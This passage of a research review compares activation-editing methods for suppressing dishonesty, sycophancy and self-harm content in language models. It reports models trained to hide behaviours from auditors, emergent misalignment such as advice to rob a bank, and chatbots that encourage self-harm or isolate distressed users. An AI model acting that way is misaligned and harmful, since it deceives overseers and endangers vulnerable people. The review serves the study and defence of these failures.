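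But honesty steering does more than block orders. Its largest gains on MASK came in scenarios about known and supplied facts, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues class as incentive-driven. Herbster and colleagues also applied the direction to AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide a behaviour from investigators. An automated investigator found the hidden behaviour 83–91% of the time with steering and 42–44% without it.

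In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to their crewmates, applying target steering to the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%, and mirror steering raised it to 80%. Herbster and colleagues attribute these gains to the impostors being more honest, because they find that neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. But target steering lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so it may also have made the impostors worse players. The mirror steering result is therefore better evidence that honesty raised the win rate.

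A final test used a copy of Llama that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning lowered the model's MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method. The fine-tuning also raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% or 20.8%.

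### Repairing a model trained to give bad medical advice

In a separate 2026 experiment, the experimenter tried to remove the bad behaviour itself from a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran the fine-tuned and original models side by side on the same question, and at selected points replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's.

The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks. It added one component at a time, keeping it only if answers to medical multiple-choice questions became safer and a science score didn't fall too far. It kept 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A judge model then rated written answers to 36 new questions without being shown which method had produced them.

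| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no edit | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Activations pasted at 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safety | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One learned feature edited | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Few-shot prompting beat both of the other activation methods and came close to pasting on safe answers. A gap of four unsafe answers could easily be chance, but the gap between one and nine is much less likely to be.

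Multiple-choice scores were again misleading. When the experimenter added the bad-advice direction to the original model, its multiple-choice margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the edit and 12 with a random direction.

Pasting also worked in Llama-3.1-8B, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. This required changing one of the search settings, and each model had only one run. The method needs both the original and fine-tuned models in memory, so it makes sense only if the fine-tuning added something worth keeping.

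### Why an edit cannot supply missing knowledge

A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. Suppose that a question has two equally plausible answers and that nothing the model learned favours either. Its activation $h$ is then unrelated to which answer $Y$ is true, and so is anything the later layers $g$ compute from the edited activation:

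$$P\big(g(h+\alpha v) = Y\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and } \alpha$$

If an activation contains the correct answer, an edit can help the later layers use it. Otherwise, an edit can change which answer the model guesses, but not how often the guess is right. It can still reduce false statements by making the model decline to answer.

If this is right, edits should work well on lies about known facts, fairly well on misconceptions, and badly on invented facts. The results on lying fit this prediction, since LIARS' BENCH and AI Liar score a model against the answers it gives to plain questions, and AI Liar drops questions that the model gets wrong without being told to lie. The medical experiment fits too. Three example answers can't teach a model the right dose for a child, so the 23 safe answers after few-shot prompting suggest that the fine-tuned model had kept most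 of its medical knowledge.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of invented facts in *Detection Without Correction*. They gave seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 TriviaQA questions and steered along a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers at any of the six strengths tried in each model.

The argument predicts this result for facts the models never learned, but the zeros may not be strong support for it. Some of the wrong answers were probably slips on facts the models had learned, and even random changes should occasionally fix an answer, so a few corrections should have appeared. An edit too weak to change the output would also produce zeros. Roy and colleagues edited one layer at one token, and acknowledge that their settings may explain the result.

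A better test would first separate the questions the model sometimes answers correctly, for example when someone rephrases them or samples many replies, from those it always gets wrong. If steering draws out knowledge the model already has, it should correct some wrong answers in the first group and almost none in the second. Without this check, the argument is hard to refute, because any successful correction could count as proof that the model already had the knowledge.

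The argument also implies that an edit can make a model more likely to report what it represents as true while making it less accurate. For example, target steering in Llama-3.3-70B raised honesty on MASK by 28 points and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 16.

When a model lacks a fact, detecting the gap may be more useful than editing the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, Roy and colleagues' probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor, at 0.75. But the probe works before the model has written anything, so an operator could use it to send a doubtful question to a search tool first.

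## Suppressing self-harm content

Self-harm has the thinnest evidence of the four categories. Only one comparison of activation edits, published in September 2026, appears to score self-harm separately, and its grading doesn't distinguish a supportive reply from a curt refusal. The other evidence comes from probes, results for broader categories of harm, and a few published conversations.

### Three possible targets

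An edit could target every mention of self-harm, or only text that encourages it or gives practical help with it. It could also be designed to improve poor replies to people in distress, such as those that miss a hint of suicidal thoughts.

Suppressing all discussion of self-harm makes it harder for a model to reply well to people in distress. Someone who hints at suicidal thoughts may need the model to ask about them directly, which it can't do if it avoids the subject.

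Suppose an activation has one component for the topic of self-harm and one for encouraging it. Harmful text about self-harm is at (1, 1), everyday text at (0, 0) and supportive text about self-harm at (1, 0). Contrasting harmful text with everyday text gives the direction (1, 1), and ablating it moves the supportive text to (0.5, −0.5), which halves its topic component. Contrasting harmful text with supportive text instead gives the direction (0, 1), and ablating that leaves the supportive text unchanged.

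In real conversations, chatbots may merely fail to discourage self-harm more often than they encourage it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases and discouraged it, for example by pointing to outside help, in only 56.4%. Some of the remaining replies may have followed an earlier referral, and logs of delusional spirals don't represent ordinary use. Still, an edit that removed all encouragement could leave most of the inadequate replies unchanged.

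### Reading self-harm from activations

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models represent self-harm, but it tested only probes and did not edit activations. It used social media posts from two datasets. The X-Sensitive sample had 200 posts about self-harm and 200 with no sensitive content of any kind. The SH-Detection sample had 300 posts about self-harm and 300 controls that could be about anything else.

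They ran four chat models on the posts and recorded the residual stream at each post's last token. At every layer, they trained a logistic probe with five-fold cross-validation and computed a difference-of-means direction. To measure how well that direction separates the classes, they used Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two classes' average projections divided by the typical spread within a class.

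Each cell gives the result for X-Sensitive first and SH-Detection second.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Cohen's $d$ at that layer | Cosine between early and late directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 2.03 | 0.29 / 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.81 / 0.95 | 1.26 / 2.06 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 / 0.97 | 1.14 / 2.08 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 1.18 | 0.24 / 0.14 |

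Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the lower scores on X-Sensitive to differences between the datasets, such as its figurative language. The probes missed posts that used metaphor, referred to pop culture, or discussed self-harm in a legal or news context. Their false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and third-person accounts of a crisis. An edit should leave these posts alone, and the probes' mistakes suggest that they partly detect the topic of self-harm.

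Gemma has one of the best probes but the weakest separation along a single direction. If the projections of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, a direction with separation $d$ has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Gemma on SH-Detection this gives about 0.80, compared with 0.97 for the full probe. Much of the signal therefore lies outside that direction, and ablating it would probably leave the model able to recognise self-harm in other ways. Even the 0.80 may be too high, because Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe no held-out posts for this step.

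### What the rotating direction means for choosing a layer

The probes worked best at 93 to 97% of the models' depth, which was always the last or second-to-last layer. Edits usually work best in the middle layers, so this is a poor place for them. The last layer's output feeds into no attention head, so changing it affects only the choice of the next token.

Taking the direction from a late layer and applying it in the middle is risky too, because the direction rotates. Directions from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of a model had only 0.14 to 0.38. If an activation lies along the direction for its own layer, and an engineer ablates a direction whose cosine with it is $c$, the share removed is

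$$1 - (1 - c^2) = c^2$$

A direction computed at the opposite end of the model from the edited layer would remove 2% to 14% of the signal, and one computed at the next layer would remove 58% to 84%. Engineers should therefore compute a separate direction for each layer they edit.

Some of the rotation may come from using activations at the last token. In the early layers, these activations contain little information from the rest of the post, so the early directions may partly reflect how posts end.

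In Llama-3.2-3B, the SH-Detection direction separated the classes best at layer 14 of 28, with a $d$ of 2.20, although the probe kept improving until layer 27. Layer 14 would be a sensible first choice for an edit because the change could still affect the half of the model that follows, though it is unknown whether it would.

These directions also come from posts that people wrote, so, like AurA's neuron scores, they reflect how the model processes text rather than how it generates it. Subtracting such a direction while the model processes a user's message could make it less likely to detect that the user is at risk.

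### A vector for each kind of harm

SafeSteer uses a separate vector for each category of harm and is meant to make replies safe without making the model refuse. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) recorded the output of the attention heads at each layer and averaged it over all tokens. A category's vector is the mean for safe text minus the mean for unsafe text in that category. They added each vector at the layer they computed it from, usually layer 14 of 32.

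They also tested a pruned version, which pairs safe and unsafe examples, measures the length of the difference between their activations, and keeps the half of the pairs with the longest differences. They reason that a short difference means the model barely distinguishes the harm from the subject. This makes sense when both examples in a pair are on the same subject. But if pairs are matched randomly, the longest differences may come from examples on unrelated subjects, and pruning would strengthen the topic confound.

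Ghosh and colleagues tested self-harm only as part of "physical harm", a category in CatQA, which is a set of harmful questions with 50 per category. They tried two kinds of harmless text. The first was matched questions that GPT-4 wrote by changing each harmful question as little as possible, so that a question about encouraging self-harm became one about discouraging it. The second was everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 judged safety, and a reward model scored coherence, usually between 0 and 4.

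| Model | Harmless text | Unsafe replies | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Matched questions | 80% → 55% | 2.41 → 2.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Everyday instructions | 80% → 0% | 2.29 → 1.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matched questions | 80% → 0% | 2.93 → 1.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Everyday instructions | 80% → 0% | 2.98 → 2.52 |

Everyday instructions seem to work better in Llama-2-7B, but this may be because the resulting vectors make the model produce gibberish, which a judge that looks only for unsafe content would probably not flag. Three of the four published samples from these vectors are gibberish, including a reply to a question about self-harm content that consists mostly of "and" and "in". The reward model's helpfulness score for this setting even rose, from 0.78 to 0.93.

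The matched questions keep the subject constant, so they come closer to isolating encouragement and assistance. With them, more than half of Llama-2-7B's replies were still unsafe. Selecting activations by whether GPT-4 judged the model's own reply unsafe lowered the unsafe rate further, to 40%.

### The one comparison that scores self-harm separately

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, tested ten steering methods on 200 self-harm prompts from BeaverTails, along with six other categories. Their own method, CAM-Steer, handles prompts that involve several kinds of harm at once. For each category it compares the activation at the last prompt token with the average safe and unsafe activations and computes a risk score from 0 to 1. It then combines the categories' safety directions in proportion to their scores and rotates the activation towards the result:

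$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; z + \sin\theta\; d)$$

Here $z$ is the original activation and $d$ is the part of the combined direction perpendicular to $z$, both scaled to length 1. The angle $\theta$ grows with the risk. The rotation preserves the activation's length but can greatly change its direction. The maximum angle for self-harm was 37.5° in Llama and 150° in Qwen. At 150° the cosine is −0.87, so the edited activation points mostly opposite to the original.

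The table gives the share of self-harm prompts for which GPT-4.1-mini judged that the model hadn't carried out the harmful request. K-Steering edits activations using a nonlinear classifier instead of a fixed direction.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 86.5% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 89.5% | 91.5% | 99.5% |
| SafeSteer, given the true category | 89.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
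| K-Steering | 70.0% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| CAM-Steer | 97.0% | 95.5% | 99.0% |

Only CAM-Steer clearly helped Llama, raising the number of blocked requests from 173 to 194 out of 200. SafeSteer blocked five more requests than the unedited model, which could easily be chance, even though it was the only method given the correct category for each prompt. Five of the ten methods made Llama less safe on self-harm. Gemma had almost no room to improve. The gain in Qwen was small enough to be chance in this run, although two further runs with new samples for the directions reached 97.0% and 98.5%.

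Wang and colleagues used the same 200 safe examples for every category, so their self-harm direction also contains the difference between self-harm and other subjects. The grading counts a bare refusal as a success, so it wouldn't show whether this made supportive replies worse. They tested for excessive refusals with 200 XSTest prompts that are harmless but can sound dangerous. Llama's score fell from 94.5% to 85.0% with contrastive activation addition and was 96.0% with CAM-Steer, but they didn't break the results down by subject.

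One published example shows why partial suppression is dangerous. In response to a prompt that combined self-harm with violence, CAM-Steer offered support and withheld harmful details. Two of the other methods began with crisis support but then gave harmful details, so a grader that only checked for a crisis referral would have passed all three replies.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) edits the activations of individual tokens while the model writes. It sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns and labels a pattern harmful if it appears disproportionately often in harmful responses. When a token matches a harmful pattern, the edit rotates its activation using the difference between that pattern and the nearest benign one. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the rate of harmful replies on one benchmark from 87.3% to 30.6%, while refusals on safe prompts rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%.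 Adding a refusal direction eliminated the harmful replies but made the model refuse 96.5% of the safe prompts.

Garg and colleagues don't break the results down by category, so the effect on self-harm is unknown. One of the benign patterns that TRACE steers towards is a reference to outside legal or professional resources, which would suit self-harm better than a refusal. But if most of the training responses that mention self-harm are harmful, the labelling rule will treat a pattern as harmful even if it only indicates that self-harm is the topic.

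### Edits that change replies to people in distress

Work on the third target is mostly exploratory. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other roles. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users can push a model away from the assistant end. Activation capping acts only when the projection onto this direction $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

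$$h' = h + \max(\tau - v\cdot h,\; 0)\,v$$

In one long conversation, a simulated or real user told Qwen 3 32B that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. The unedited model presented itself as the user's only confidant, encouraged them to withdraw from others and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With its activations capped, the model remained supportive but suggested connecting with other people. The example is promising because the edit improved the reply without making the model avoid the subject. But it is only one conversation, and the paper does not settle how a model should respond to vulnerable users.

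In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) tried to stop models from reading too much into vague statements of distress, such as feeling "emotionally unsettled". They subtracted a direction for over-interpretation from the models' activations and tested each model on 50 prompts. Subtracting it at moderate strengths reduced over-interpretation in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without making many more replies disengaged. At higher strengths, some of the over-interpretation returned.

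Bedoui and colleagues deliberately excluded crisis language and any intention of self-harm from their prompts, so the result may not carry over to conversations about self-harm. Reducing over-interpretation could even be harmful there, because a model that infers less from what people write may also miss an indirect reference to suicide. On unfamiliar framings, a classifier using only the words of the prompt predicted over-interpretation better than their probes did, so the direction may partly encode wording.

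Steering can also make crisis replies worse. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) deliberately amplifies harmful traits. In one exchange, a user in crisis expressed hope of making things better. The unedited model encouraged the user and gave crisis contacts, and its reply scored 5 out of 5. The steered model told the user that they couldn't fix things themselves and that someone else would save them, but its reply still scored 3.

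### Grading a reply to someone in distress

The criteria in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a mental health benchmark, could be used to grade these edits. The highest-scoring replies acknowledge the person's distress, check their safety and suggest healthier ways of coping that suit their age and culture. They also give accurate local crisis lines, encourage professional or peer support, ask about a crisis plan and follow up. Replies that validate the distress but omit these steps score lower.

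The benchmark also penalises replies that wrongly assume a crisis. A strong enough steering vector could make a model give crisis advice to a student writing about suicide prevention. A judge that only checks whether the model assisted with self-harm would count that reply as safe.

The test messages shouldn't be limited to explicit statements about suicide. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, defines a crisis as a serious situation in which distress becomes overwhelming and may threaten a person's safety, well-being or ability to function. None of the edits described here appears to have been graded on this wider range of messages with criteria like those in *TrustMH-Bench*, so there is no good evidence yet that activation editing improves replies to people at risk of self-harm.

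## Comparing the categories and the alternatives to editing

The percentages in the last four sections aren't comparable across categories, because the models, datasets, graders and starting rates all differ. Ranking the categories fairly requires studies that apply one method to several behaviours. Few such studies exist, and most of them amplify behaviours instead of suppressing them. Of those covered here, only the BeaverTails comparison described above scores self-harm separately.

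### Which behaviours move most

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (May 2026) covers toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document or adding claims it doesn't support). The researchers steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, *towards* each behaviour to generate harmful examples for training classifiers that detect harm. They computed the steering vectors in four ways: as a mean difference, as a mean difference rescaled to length 1, with a logistic probe, and with a recursive feature machine, which is a nonlinear learning method.

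Unfaithfulness responded most to steering and toxicity least. A judge model rated how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour, and for toxicity the correlation between steering strength and rating was only 0.12 in one model and 0.14 in the other. This may be partly because many of the "toxic" examples in the contrast data were mild, since the researchers treated the top 40% of RealToxicityPrompts texts by toxicity score as toxic and the bottom 40% as harmless.

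The study also found that stronger steering made the replies to different prompts more alike in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. To test whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the harmful examples in a classifier's training data with steered replies from the smaller model. For every behaviour except toxicity, the best steered set produced a better classifier than replies from a model prompted to misbehave. But only 29 of 112 steering settings beat prompting: 19 for unfaithfulness, eight for sycophancy and two for hallucination.

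Settings whose replies the judge rated as more harmful tended to produce worse classifiers, so choosing the setting with the highest rating would have been a mistake. The correlation between rating and classifier quality was −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. Combining the rating with coherence changed the correlation for unfaithfulness to −0.05, and adding a measure of variety raised it to 0.27 at best, which could still be chance with 28 settings per behaviour. The three-part score predicted classifier quality better when the researchers steered a single layer, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65.

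Bas and Novak also amplified behaviours in their November 2025 study, and compared steering to telling the model to act them out. The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
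| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Hallucination showed one of the largest effects, scoring over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. Some of that gain may come from rambling, irrelevant answers, which a judge could easily score as hallucinations. Across all behaviours, average coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, and average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80.

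In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two models towards 53 traits and found the largest gains for exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. They call a trait "steerable" if it scores below 70 out of 100 without steering and gains at least 10 points with it, and "natural" if it already scores 70 or more and gains at most 10. Sycophancy would therefore count as natural in a model that flattered every user, even though that model would most need editing.

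### Why easy amplification does not imply easy suppression

Amplification can change the rate of a behavior more than suppression can, partly because the behavior may be rare to begin with. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its replies, amplification can raise that rate by up to 95 percentage points, but suppression can lower it by at most five.

A behaviour may also be harder to suppress than to amplify because it has several causes inside the model. One effective direction is enough to amplify it, but suppression has to deal with every cause. Suppose that two independent mechanisms each produce a false claim in 30% of replies, so that 51% of replies contain at least one. Strengthening one mechanism until it acts in 90% of replies raises the total to 93%, while removing it entirely only lowers the total to 30%.

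Izawa and colleagues tested suppression and amplification with the same method. For suppression, they used system prompts that told the model to adopt the trait, so that the edit had something to suppress. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best edit scored 100.0 for suppressing evil, 91.4 for sycophancy and 73.1 for hallucination. Amplification worked better for hallucination, which reached 69.0, than for evil, which reached only 22.3 when they edited the residual stream. Hallucination was easier to suppress in Llama-3.1-8B, where the suppression scores were 99.9 for evil, 91.5 for sycophancy and 91.2 for hallucination. The suppression scores may be optimistic, because cancelling an instruction could be easier than removing behavior the model learned in training.

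The same mismatch appears in sparse autoencoder features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. This caused the models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best produced such answers in well-behaved models did not consistently remove them from the misaligned ones. Strengthening a feature that the fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked better. In Llama fine-tuned on the medical advice, steering towards a feature for statements about the assistant's role lowered the rate of harmful answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

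### Persona vectors at run time

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and tested them mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Their method starts from a description of a trait and computes a mean difference from 200 responses. Bas and Novak later followed the same arrangement of prompts and questions.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors at run time in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This pushed trait scores below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when they suppressed hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40% at the highest strength. The unedited models scored only 4% to 34% on these traits, so some had little to suppress.

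Run-time suppression can make a model lose some of its knowledge. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Before this training, the model had no basis for stating either these facts or invented ones, so learning the facts could also make it more likely to invent things. Hallucination did rise, and Chen and Arditi tried two ways of reducing it.

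| Model | Hallucination score, 0–100 | Correct answers about the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 20 | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | higher | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, vector subtracted at run time | about 20 | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | about 20 | 79% |

Subtracting the vector at run time removed more than half of what the model had learned, and it substantially lowered MMLU accuracy as well.

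### Steering during training

The last row of the table describes preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector while the model is being fine-tuned and removes it afterwards. Adding hallucination to prevent hallucination sounds backwards, but a simplified case shows the logic. Suppose that the training data fit best when the activation's projection onto the trait direction is $t$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce $t$. If an engineer adds a vector of length $c$ along that direction during training, the weights only have to produce the rest:

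$$\text{projection after removing the vector} = t - c$$

If the model starts at 1 and the data would move it to 4, adding a vector of length 3 during training leaves the finished model at 1. With harmless data that would cause no change, the same vector would push the model below its starting point. Chen and Arditi saw this when they trained on accurate medical answers with the vector added. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, with almost no change in MMLU accuracy.

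Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering under harder conditions by fine-tuning on data that openly displayed the trait, which raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The next table shows the scores after training with the strongest vector they tried.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

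MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, but most of the unwanted behaviour remained in five of the six cases. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers, which may explain some of the difference. The results don't show that run-time subtraction suppresses traits better, because Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which had far less of each trait.

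Preventative steering also requires control over fine-tuning and a good guess about which trait the data will teach the model. It can't help an operator who has already received a badly trained model.

### Evidence for a shared cause

If the categories shared a cause, one edit might suppress several of them. The 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* gave an early hint of this. It describes a vector built from 5,000 pairs of answers to opinion questions, in which one answer in each pair matched the user's stated view. Subtracting the vector from the activations of Llama-2-7B improved the model's TruthfulQA answers, and adding it made them worse. For example, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you when the vector was added, but that you would be fine when it was subtracted.

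TruthfulQA questions don't mention the user's opinions, so the result suggests that siding with a user and repeating a popular error have something in common. But the experiment included no random vectors for comparison. TruthfulQA questions often have two obvious answers, the popular one and the true one, and a commenter pointed out that almost any change to the activations might switch the model from one to the other. The vector also changed TruthfulQA answers more than it changed answers to questions written to elicit sycophancy, which is odd for a sycophancy vector.

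Stronger evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. A version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. They steered with 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In their explanation, a model learns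 many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters more likely to give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this kind of explanation by removing the suspected directions before training could strengthen them. Qwen2.5-14B processed identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf computed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. Their average overlap was 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces would score below 0.001.

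Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may block too much to be useful. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to 45.4%. Removing random directions during fine-tuning changed nothing. The result supports a shared cause for recklessness across four subjects, including code and sport, in one model. It doesn't show that sycophancy, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm share a cause, because the four subjects weren't four kinds of misbehaviour.

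### Evidence against a single direction

The features that Wang and colleagues found have different effects. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Suppressing the toxic persona alone would therefore probably do little to reduce misinformation.

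Encouragement of self-harm can also occur without the other behaviours. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with no safety training suggested suicide to vulnerable users without being asked, yet wasn't broadly misaligned. The behaviour does have some connection with emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for crisis response and empathetic language, so narrow training on another subject might worsen a model's replies to people in distress.

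Even sycophancy doesn't correspond to a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for agreement and praise are nearly at right angles. Aamir and Bin Adil cite work by Baez and colleagues that separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions, which weakens the 2023 post's case for a common direction. They also note that the sceptical persona vectors tested by Kelkar and colleagues reduce sycophancy, as the purpose-built sycophancy vector does, but point in largely different directions from it.

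Research on fine-tuning gives mixed evidence on whether these traits share a common direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured movement along seven trait directions, including sycophancy and honesty, in four models. A single axis, consisting mainly of lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation. But in Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless maths problems moved the activations the same way as bad medical advice did, only less far, so some of the axis must reflect fine-tuning in general.

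Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that hallucination and sycophancy have different causes. Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests in a standard test after fine-tuning on hallucinated answers, but with 8% after fine-tuning on sycophantic ones. The two datasets may differ in other ways, but a single shared cause should have produced more similar results.

The shared attention heads that Izawa and colleagues found don't settle the question either, because they also matter for harmless traits such as humour and so probably handle personas in general. Harmful training can evidently worsen several behaviours at once through features that overlap only partly. Suppressing all four categories will therefore probably take several edits.

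### Editing compared with prompting

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, EACL 2026) compared steering with prompting as ways to control the topic, sentiment, reading level or toxicity of summaries. The study tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chats, news articles and scientific papers.

Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B's news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08. A prompt asking for a positive tone raised it to 0.27, and a steering vector at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but strong steering made them repetitive and sometimes false. Steering towards positive sentiment, for instance, could add happy events that weren't in the source.

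Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best. To shift sentiment by half a point, Gemma 12B needed a steering strength of about 0.5 with the prompt and about 1.5 without it. The combination still damaged the text at high strengths.

This is good evidence about tone and topic but not about suppressing toxicity, because the source texts contained almost no toxicity and subtracting the toxicity vector had little to remove. Braun and colleagues also found that, without a prompt encouraging toxicity, steering *towards* it worked only at strengths that ruined the text.

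*Mind the coherence gap* compared prompting with a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that steers autoencoder features. The test covered ten goals in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the paper concluded that prompting was cheaper and more reliable.

In the comparisons in earlier sections, prompting did better than editing on misconceptions in LLaMA-7B, but editing did better on caving in Llama-3.2-3B. Because prompting takes so little effort, it makes sense to try it first and to count only the improvement an edit adds to a good prompt.

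### Editing compared with fine-tuning

Direct comparisons with fine-tuning are rarer. In the toxicity experiments, the edit that matched preference training did more damage to ordinary text.

Fine-tuning can also repair emergent misalignment with little data. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Building a persona vector typically takes 200 responses, so editing doesn't save data here. On a wider set of tests, however, some misbehaviour remained above its original level after longer retraining.

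The repair may have been easy because the damage was recent and narrow. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misalignment. Sycophancy, for example, can come from the main post-training, so it could be much harder to train away.

### What laboratories have published

The laboratories' own papers on these tools describe experiments rather than edits to models in public products. The most relevant papers from OpenAI and Anthropic's fellowship programme date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what laboratories do in late 2026.

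Wang and colleagues at OpenAI were most interested in detection. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment began to appear on the test when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. They therefore proposed monitoring such features during training as an early warning, and advised developers to check the accuracy of data used near the end of training. This was a favourable case for detection, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

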